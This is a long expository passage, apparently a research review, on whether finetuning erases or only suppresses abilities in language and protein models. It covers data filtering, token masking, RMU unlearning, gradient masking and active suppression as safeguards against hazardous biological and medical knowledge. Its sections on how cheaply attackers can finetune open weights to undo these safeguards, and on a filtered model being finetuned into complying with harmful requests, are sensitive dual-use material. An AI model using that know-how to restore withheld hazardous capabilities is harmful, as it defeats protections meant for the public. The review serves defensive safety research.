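Luo and colleagues pretrained models with 12.6 million parameters on all the rules for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training for up to 10 million steps on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Producing a sequence takes 15 rule choices, so the full grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion. The narrowed grammar allows 24 × 3¹⁵, or about 344 million, which is one in 32,768 of the full grammar's sequences.

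They first measured how often the models used deleted rules in sequences they generated themselves. The share was about one half at the start, as in the full grammar, and soon fell to nearly zero at every level. The lowest level changed first and the root last. The time the change took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to

*k*^(ℓ/2),

where *k* is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three rules kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below, and the root about five times as long as the lowest level.

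Higher levels change later because deleting a high-level rule has little effect on any single token. Several other choices lie between the rule and the token, and averaging over them reduces the effect. Luo and colleagues calculated that the typical change in a token's probability shrinks roughly as 1/*k*^(ℓ/2), so the first gradient is weaker by the same factor. The calculation assumes that finetuning only changes how the network uses fixed features. When they trained a simplified network for which this is true, its timing matched the real network's at level 1 but was too slow at higher levels, so the explanation fits the measurements less well than the timing formula does.

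To test whether the models still represented the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues took a sequence that used only kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym. If a model still represents the two as synonyms, its internal activity should be nearly the same for both sequences. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps than the model took to stop producing deleted rules. They also trained a simple classifier to read a hidden symbol from the model's activity on kept rules, and it continued to work on deleted rules for about as long.

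For a long time, the model could still interpret the deleted rules but rarely generated them. If the first part of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model predicted the continuation almost as well as possible, but used kept rules for nearly all of it, so even a prompt full of deleted rules failed to bring them back. Much later, the model also lost the ability to interpret the deleted rules, and its continuations often no longer fitted what came before.

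### Why a higher learning rate erases more

The learning rate affects the two kinds of loss differently. Luo and colleagues trained their models with Adam, which scales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate *η*, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about *ηt* in *t* steps. If the direction varies at random from batch to batch, most of the movement cancels out, and the weight drifts only about *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a distance *d* is therefore

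*t* = *d*/*η* under a steady push, and *t* = (*d*/*η*)² under random drift.

If the learning rate is tripled, a change should take a third as many steps if a steady push causes it, and a ninth as many if random drift does. For example, if a steady push makes a model stop producing the deleted rules after 900 steps, and random drift erases its representations of them after 900,000, tripling the rate should reduce these to 300 and 100,000 steps.

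Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, with three random seeds each. The decline in output followed the first formula, since at every level the curves for the three rates coincided when the number of steps was multiplied by the learning rate. The decline in representations followed the second formula, since the curves coincided only when the number of steps was multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly with the square root of time, as expected from random drift.

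This suggests that finetuning suppresses the output directly but loses the representations only as a side effect. The narrowed data creates no pressure to remove or preserve them, so random changes gradually degrade them.

Another possible explanation is that training kept pushing down the deleted rules and eventually damaged the representations as well. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of falling further, but the representations decayed exactly as before.

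Because of the square, if the learning rate is cut to a tenth, suppressing the output takes ten times as many steps, but the representations take a hundred times as many to disappear. At the same level of suppression, training with the lower rate therefore leaves more of the representations intact, and the ability should be easier to bring back.

Results on ordinary text fit this pattern. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English to a loss of 3.2 nats, then finetuned them on Spanish until they reached the same loss on Spanish. At lower learning rates the models forgot less English, with diminishing returns, and the number of finetuning steps rose in inverse proportion to the rate. These results don't show whether the higher English loss came from suppressed output or lost representations. Palit and colleagues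 found that a higher rate also deepens the collapse that later reverses, so part of the extra forgetting at high rates may be easy to undo.

Marek and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting, even at high learning rates, by mixing old data into the finetuning. Text generated by the model worked about as well as real pretraining text. Luo and colleagues included none of the deleted rules, so their models had no such protection. A filter that misses some documents may accidentally provide a little of this protection.

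### Weight decay and a pull towards the old weights

Random drift is not the only thing that moves weights during finetuning. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

*θ* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*θ*,

where *θ* is the weight and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. Luo and colleagues compared this with a pull towards the pretrained value *θ*₀:

*θ* ← *θ* + *ηλ*(*θ*₀ − *θ*).

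Either one alone brings the weights close to its target in about 1/(*ηλ*) steps. For example, this is 100,000 steps when the learning rate *η* is 0.0001 and *λ* is 0.1.

Neither weight decay nor the pull towards the old weights changed how quickly the models stopped producing the deleted rules, because that happened long before 1/(*ηλ*) steps had passed. Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner when 1/(*ηλ*) was shorter than the time random drift would have taken. When it was longer, drift had already done most of the damage, so decay made little difference. A weak pull towards the old weights delayed the loss, and a strong one preserved the representations for the whole run, while the model's use of deleted rules stayed low.

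A developer who wants to restore the ability later could therefore suppress it in the model's output while preserving the underlying representations. To remove the ability, it would be better to use weight decay, a higher learning rate and many more steps, since the output doesn't show when the representations disappear. Both recommendations are extrapolations from a small artificial language, and a developer would also have to check how such training affects the abilities the model should keep.

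### Relearning the deleted rules

To measure relearning, Luo and colleagues took models from different points in the narrowed training and retrained them on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. They also measured how long an untrained network of the same size took to reach that point when trained on the full grammar.

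| Level | Start after suppression, representations intact | Latest start, representations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (root) | Faster than from initialization | Faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (tokens) | Slower | Slower |

While the representations were intact, the advantage was greatest at the highest levels. This makes sense because those levels take the longest to learn in pretraining, where each level above the second needs about six times as much data as the one below, and a model that has already been taught them can skip most of that training. The advantage shrank the longer the narrowed training lasted, and from the latest starting point only the root was still faster to relearn than to learn from initialization. The test used one random seed, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact point at which any level loses its advantage.

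At the lowest level, having learned something before can even be a handicap. An untrained network learns which pairs of tokens are valid within very few steps, and it has no bias against the deleted pairs. The finetuned network has learned to give those pairs almost no probability and must first undo this.

The same handicap explains why relearning slowed well before the representations began to fade. The probability of the deleted rules kept falling as the narrowed training went on, even after the model had practically stopped using them. If the correct token's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the difference is hard to notice in generated text, but the log odds drop by another 4.6. When the rule returns to the data, the upward push on the token's logit depends on the difference between the token's actual and predicted frequency, which is nearly the same in both cases. The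 logit therefore rises at about the same speed but has further to go when the probability starts lower.

The modified loss that stops pushing tokens down past a set margin should therefore make early relearning faster, because it limits how far those tokens have to rise again. Luo and colleagues used this loss only to study how the representations decay, and did not retrain those models on the full grammar.

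### French after English-only training

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real languages. They translated several hundred thousand web documents between English and French and rebuilt each one by choosing the language of every sentence at random. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on 3.28 billion tokens of this text, then continued training it on English alone. Each step of finetuning used about 33,000 tokens.

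The model stopped writing French well before step 100, by which point it had trained on 3.3 million tokens of English, or 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. Luo and colleagues measured this by comparing the model's internal activity for a French sentence with its activity for the same words shuffled. If the two are similar, the activity no longer reflects what word order contributes. They also checked whether a coherent French context helped the model predict the next sentence more than unrelated French sentences did. Coherent context helped as much in French as in English before the representations began to deteriorate, but it hardly helped in French by the end of the English-only training.

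They then returned models from four points to the bilingual text and measured their loss on French sentences:

| Steps of English-only training | Tokens, as a share of pretraining | Recovery of French |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Almost immediate |
| 1,000 | 1% | Much slower, nearly as slow as for a model trained only on English |
| 10,000 | 10% | As above |
| 100,000 | 100% | As above |

Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the model lost most of the benefit of having learned French. It still had an advantage over an untrained network, but so did the model trained only on English, because much of what a model learns from English also helps with French.

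This is a surprisingly short time, since 1.6 billion tokens of French might have been expected to leave more of a head start after only 33 million tokens of English. Weight decay can't be the reason, because at the settings used it would take about 170,000 steps to have its full effect, and forgetting followed a similar course without it. Forgetting also looked similar when the model continued on French alone, and in a model trained on English and Turkish, which have much less grammar in common than English and French do. But there was only one finetuning run for each language, and a model this small may have had little capacity to keep a language it was no longer trained on.

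Marosi and Antal's once-taught chess models kept their advantage for longer, even after up to 64 million tokens of narrowed training. One likely reason is that in most runs the replies to check stayed in the input, so the models still needed their representations of check to follow the games. Representing French did not help the other model predict its English-only data. If this explanation is right, deleting documents erases an ability faster than masking them in the loss, even though both make the model stop producing the material immediately. Nobody has compared the two methods directly in once-taught models, and the chess and French experiments also differ in model size and learning rate.

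There is little evidence from larger language models. Luo and colleagues finetuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, on about 835,000 Python files. They had rewritten the files to use a single style of indentation, or a single way of inserting values into text, and left the programs otherwise unchanged. They report that only "in limited cases" the models stopped producing the other styles before losing their representations of them, and they didn't test how quickly the styles came back. Formatting is also a weak test of forgetting, because a model can easily switch styles without losing any programming ability.

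Some traces of an ability can last through very long narrowed training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognition models with 109 million parameters on one language, such as German, then on another, such as French. Within 4,000 steps of the switch to French, the models' accuracy on German had fallen to the level they would reach by ignoring the audio. After much longer training on French, they were retrained on German and reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously trained only on French. Models that had started with English instead of German had almost no such advantage, so the saving came mostly from the earlier training on German rather than from early training on any other language.

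The surviving traces were mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Swapping these layers with those of a model never trained on German removed much of the advantage. Unlike the representations in the artificial grammar, the traces stopped fading after about 15,000 steps of French. French probably shares many basic sound features with German, so training on it would keep them in use, while anything specific to German words could disappear. In three of the four language pairs tested, the traces were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 steps of training on the first language and had begun to weaken by 8,400, the number used in the relearning test.

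## Medical knowledge held back from language models

A whole field of knowledge is harder to keep out of a model than one chess rule, because most documents contain at least a little of it. When Rathi and Radford labelled educational web text token by token, about 77% of the documents had at least one medical token, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as a related field that the model should still know. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and infectious disease as medical, but not psychology, public health or childcare.

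### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

A filter that removes whole medical documents also removes a lot of harmless text. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford trained marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. They collected 600 medical features from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts, not just "catheter". Running this on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to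 train a small classifier. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program, and sometimes only the words after it show which is meant.

The two kinds of filter were compared in models with 521 million parameters, with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. When two models were equally bad at medical text, the one trained with token filtering was better at biology.

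They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute than a model trained with document filtering, and over 7,000 times less than one trained with a placeholder replacing each medical token. Both factors grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is rough, though, because it apparently comes from extending a trend line. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and 7,000 times less compute corresponds to a model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any unfiltered model in the comparison.

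The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One of them had received medical words only as context, and its answer to a question about how adults get botulism listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Even so, a simple classifier could use the filtered models' internal activity to tell medical tokens from others almost as well as it could with unfiltered models. But in small models with token filtering, it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models mainly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, finetuning has to teach them both the field's vocabulary and how the field is organized.

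Finetuning also builds on everything else the model has learned, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not make relearning 7,000 times slower. Rathi and Radford finetuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers from the PubMed archive. To match the unfiltered model, the model with placeholders needed about nine times as many tokens as the one with document filtering, but by the compute measure the two differed by a factor of more than 200.

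### Why unlearning comes undone sooner

Both filtered models held out longer than one treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common unlearning method. RMU changes a model's internal activity instead of training directly on its predictions. Let *h*(*x*) be the activity in one layer when the model processes text *x*, *h*₀(*x*) the activity before unlearning, and *u* a fixed random direction. RMU adjusts the weights to minimize

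‖*h*(medical text) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)‖².

The first term pushes the activity for all medical text towards the same meaningless target, and *c* sets the size of that target. The second term keeps the activity for other text where it was, and *α* sets how much this term counts. Rathi and Radford applied both terms to the middle layer and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

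After this treatment, the model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with placeholders, but most of the difference disappeared within a couple of finetuning steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking medical tokens in the loss, and 13 times as many after replacing them.

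RMU is probably easy to undo because it leaves most of the network unchanged. The layers before and after the changed ones still contain what they learned about medicine. Since RMU pushes all medical text towards one target, a correction that works for some of the text should also help with the rest.

Lee and colleagues had traced the fast relearning of Korean to the old weights, and they found the same cause with RMU and two other unlearning methods. When they trained randomly initialized networks to imitate the unlearned models, the new networks relearned much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

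Training a new network this way is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. They replaced its weights *θ* with

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* is its scale and *α* here sets the amount of damage. They then trained the damaged network to imitate the unlearned model. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, while at *α* = 1 nothing of the old weights is left. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the compute. A developer can therefore buy resistance to relearning by destroying more of the original network and paying to repair it.

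### Putting a field into removable neurons

Even a careful filter misses some biology, because biology also appears in articles about other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such misses. The model trains on all the data, but the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted field and deletes that part afterwards.

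They used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the tokens) as the unwanted field. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons that process each token. They treated the articles in three ways:

- For articles labelled as biology, the whole network made the predictions, but they set the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so only that part learned.
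- For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- For the remaining articles, they trained the whole network in the ordinary way.

The remaining articles include biology that the labels missed, which the whole network could learn. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage with children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as the unwanted material. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. The labelled Spanish stories had already taught the reserved part to handle Spanish, so the unlabelled ones mostly changed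 that part too. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

The Wikipedia experiment compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to perform equally badly. A negative number means the method improved the result.

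| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the removed ones.

Shilov and colleagues then finetuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. They also tested RMU, applied to the unfiltered model.

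| Method | Biology tokens to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

The filtered models needed a lot of finetuning. The whole training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered model needed the equivalent of two-thirds of that. The small percentages that Marosi and Antal found for Rust and astronomy are mostly for closing half of a gap, whereas these models had to close all of it.

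The model trained with gradient masking was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, and a generally weaker model may learn any subject more slowly. To check whether this explained the masked model's resistance to relearning biology, Shilov and colleagues finetuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models in the same way. These checkpoints, from steps 8,500 and 8,000 of 9,689, had about the same general loss as the masked model or slightly higher. The masked model relearned biology in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, so its resistance did not simply come from being a worse model. Its loss fell faster at first, however, which suggests that gradient masking had suppressed part of its biology knowledge only superficially.

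A developer who wants both a restricted and a full version could in principle get them from one run by keeping a copy from before the deletion. This works poorly with the settings above, because even before the deletion the model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less compute. With larger reserved parts and looser masking, the matching unfiltered model used 30% less compute before the deletion and 88% less after it, compared with 95% less for the weak filter. These changes therefore improved the full version but left more biology in the restricted one.

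### Training against medical text

Filtering gives the unwanted text a weight of zero. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi went further and gave some of it a negative weight. They first removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents, with a learning rate five times as high. Under plain gradient descent, this would amount to minimizing roughly

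(loss on the remaining text) − 0.1 × (loss on medical text).

The match is only approximate, because their optimizer rescales every step. The extra steps add about 2% to the cost of training.

A negative weight trains the model directly against medical text, which a low positive weight can't do. The push against a token is then proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so it gets stronger as *p* falls, whereas in ordinary training the push against an unwanted token fades. This loss doesn't limit how bad the model can become at medical text, so the ordinary training steps between the negative ones have to protect its other abilities.

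Glarou and Jaggi finetuned the models on PubMed papers until their loss on other PubMed papers matched an unfiltered model's. They did the same with token filtering and with RMU, which they used in addition to document filtering. The last three columns show the change in loss compared with the unfiltered model before finetuning, first on general web text and then on the correct answers to test questions.

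| Parameters | Method | PubMed tokens to match the unfiltered model | General text | General questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document filtering | 0.13 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 |
| 113 million | Token filtering | 0.16 million | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.80 |
| 113 million | Document filtering and RMU | 0.17 million | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.96 |
| 113 million | Document filtering and active suppression | 0.39 million | +0.02 | +0.10 | +1.01 |
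| 1,030 million | Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| 1,030 million | Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| 1,030 million | Document filtering and RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| 1,030 million | Document filtering and active suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 |

With active suppression, the small model needed 3 times as much finetuning and the large model 20 times as much. Active suppression reduced ability in biology more than document filtering did, but in the large model it did so less than token filtering or RMU. General ability fell only slightly.

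Token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than in Rathi and Radford's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi used a much more aggressive document filter. It removed 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical.

Most of the resistance to finetuning came from suppressing medicine during pretraining rather than afterwards. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed it while pretraining a 521-million-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model took 13.5 times as much finetuning as after filtering alone. When they instead trained against the same documents after pretraining, it took only 1.06 times as much. They don't know why, and leave open whether the suppressed models know less medicine or organize what they know differently.

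A high medical loss at the end of pretraining doesn't explain resistance to finetuning. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate running averages in the optimizer for the ordinary steps and the reversed ones. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing the averages raised the loss on PubMed by 11.0 nats instead of 0.5. Nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few finetuning steps, and the model needed no more tokens to match the unfiltered model than the version with separate averages did. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology papers by 25.6 nats instead of 0.6. Medical loss alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between the two versions.

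### What matching the loss on PubMed leaves out

The models trained with document filtering matched the unfiltered model after two or three finetuning steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is probably too little text to teach a model medicine, but it may be enough to teach it how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with it on PubMed partly by adapting to its style.

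Glarou and Jaggi also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. These are the results for 521 million parameters, again compared with the unfiltered model:

| Method | Before finetuning | After matching the unfiltered model on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering and RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
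| Document filtering and active suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

By this measure, the model with document filtering had recovered no medical knowledge when it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. Its loss on the answers had risen slightly. Finetuning on 0.1 million tokens therefore undid the filtering for predicting PubMed papers, but not for answering medical questions. Finetuning also removed most of the damage RMU had done and brought that model back to about the level of the filtered model it started from, which fits the idea that RMU leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

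For their two largest models, they continued finetuning to 8 million and 16 million tokens. On medical questions, the actively suppressed models still did worse than those with document filtering alone, but by the end they did no worse than those with token filtering. Active suppression therefore lost its advantage over token filtering once an attacker used several times as much data.

The choice of text probably also explains much of the difference from the Wikipedia experiment, in which filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens. In that experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of biology articles used for finetuning and testing, so the filtered models could gain little from adapting to a new style. This explanation remains untested because the two experiments also differ in subject and finetuning mixture.

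The largest figure for active suppression, 2.09 million tokens, is only about as much text as a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and the models had at most about a billion parameters. Medical knowledge may also behave differently from the hazardous knowledge it stands in for.

### Starting early or late

Filtering only the last part of pretraining takes less effort but works much less well. Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens at different points in the training of models with up to 521 million parameters. Filtering that started 40% of the way through was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss.

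They conclude that a developer could add removed material back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the models trained on medical data first and stopped later. It only shows that filtering out the data late in training doesn't remove what a model learned early.

Active suppression shows the opposite pattern, with resistance to finetuning increasing when suppression starts later. Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of suppression steps fixed and spaced them more closely when they started later. The table shows how much finetuning the models needed, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

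| Parameters | From the start | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | Not tested | 16.0 |

Closer spacing alone did not cause the difference, because using it from the start in the smallest model gave a figure of only 2.8.

The two results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data throughout, so their models never had an early period of ordinary medical training, regardless of when suppression began. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model still uses the same features for medicine and other subjects, so training against medicine damages both. At 521 million parameters, however, the late start harmed biology more than the early one did. It raised the loss on biology questions to 1.02 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.70 for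 the early start. A simpler explanation for the late start's resistance is that ordinary training gradually undoes each suppression step, and a late start leaves less time for this.

The best time to start may also depend on what the developer wants to change. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added safety material, such as refusals and harmful texts rewritten with warnings. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when this material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training. With a generation method that avoids continuations the model associates with harmful text, including the material from the start worked best. These experiments measured the models' behavior and did not test how fast they relearn withheld knowledge.

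Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested early learning more directly in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on web text, trained them on texts about music until their performance stopped improving, and then finetuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music data. All the models predicted the music texts about equally well before the chemistry stage, but the models with early exposure had forgotten less after it.

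Training on more music does not fully explain this result. In a second experiment, every model went through the music data exactly once, and only the share included in pretraining varied. Including a larger share in pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. Early exposure also helped models with a billion parameters.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network that learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. Suppose a feature matters only for music and has strength *β* in the music data. If music makes up a fraction *α* of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is *αβ*. If *αβ* is above a threshold, the network learns a separate feature for music, and later training on chemistry does not change that feature because chemistry data never activate it. Without early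 exposure, the network can learn music only by changing features it shares with other subjects, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes.

Early medical training could leave similar features behind, which would explain why late filtering removes so little. The simplified network can't be right in every detail. It can never develop a feature that it didn't learn at all in pretraining, whereas filtered models do learn medicine when finetuned on it. Feng and colleagues also measured how much the models forgot, not how fast they relearned. If their explanation applies to medicine, an ability that a filtered model gains through brief finetuning should be easier to lose than one learned in pretraining, but none of these experiments tested that.

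## Biology data removed from openly released models

Two projects larger than the medical ones filtered out viral proteins and text about biological threats, which are much closer to the real concern. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took part in both. The projects tested whether filtering still protects a model once anyone can download its weights and finetune it.

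### Language models without text on biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific writing. To find text related to biological threats, they searched every document for about 6,000 technical terms. Their strong filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which was 8% of documents in the first stage and 9% in the second. Their weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed to 5%.

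O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous biology. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the other options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

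| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing gets 25% right on both versions, so the filtered models were at chance when they rated the answers separately. In multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

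The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject. Other open models of similar size get 52–65% of the same multiple-choice questions right, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a typical released model.

O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models on scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this finetuning more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Finetuning on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. One would expect this difference between once-taught and never-taught models. Some of the once-taught chess models also recovered while training only on other positions.

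The papers were well suited to raising the scores because the test's creators had based questions on papers from the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues also finetuned on the documents their classifier rated most relevant among those the filter had removed. With 150 million tokens of each, the removed documents raised the scores less than the papers did. Finetuning on the original distribution would presumably raise the scores even more slowly.

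The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. On a new set of 1,000 questions, they did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against finetuning and such a passage used together.

Resistance to finetuning may also be limited to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After finetuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model complied about as much as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents, whereas willingness to comply requires no particular knowledge. The failed attempts to filter out Gemini's traits fit this explanation.

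### Durable and cheap to reverse

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the longest of these finetuning runs takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs 50 dollars. They conclude that reversing the safeguard costs less than 100 dollars. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours, or roughly 62,000 dollars at the 4 dollars an hour they assume for that type of chip.

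The safeguard is durable only in comparison with others. It lasts for 10,000 steps of finetuning, while a few hundred usually undo methods applied after pretraining. But a few hundred steps cost very little, and almost anyone could afford a hundred times as many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this in the version they published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where they write that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost.

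Some of the publicity when O'Brien and colleagues first released the paper in August 2025 was much more confident. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The other lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open models safe, and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien was now judging the same measurements by what an attacker could do.

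It is also unclear whether the 50-dollar run fully reverses the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes 305 million tokens. But O'Brien wrote in a 2025 summary that, although scores could rise after 300 million tokens, they remained well below those of the unfiltered model. If O'Brien is right, 50 dollars buys only a partial recovery. A run ten times as long would still cost only about 500 dollars, although more passes over the same papers might not help much.

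### Protein models without viral proteins

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Protein models, for example, can help researchers predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards against misuse in only 1.4% of the biological models that are not language models. The developers of two prominent biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, removed data on many viruses before training the versions they released openly.

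Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filtering by training protein models of five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the models learned to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Assigning equal probability to all 20 kinds would give a loss of 3.0 nats. One filter removed every viral protein, or 0.9% of the roughly 50 million sequences. A broader filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8%.

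The table shows the effect of removing only the viral proteins. The last column gives the rank correlation between a model's predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein and laboratory measurements of those effects. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
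|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 nats | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 nats | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 nats | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 nats | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 nats | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the geometric mean probability given to the correct amino acid falls by about 16%. The broader filter raised the largest model's loss by about 0.26 nats. For mutations, only the changes in the two largest models are clearly greater than chance. Neither filter changed the loss on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

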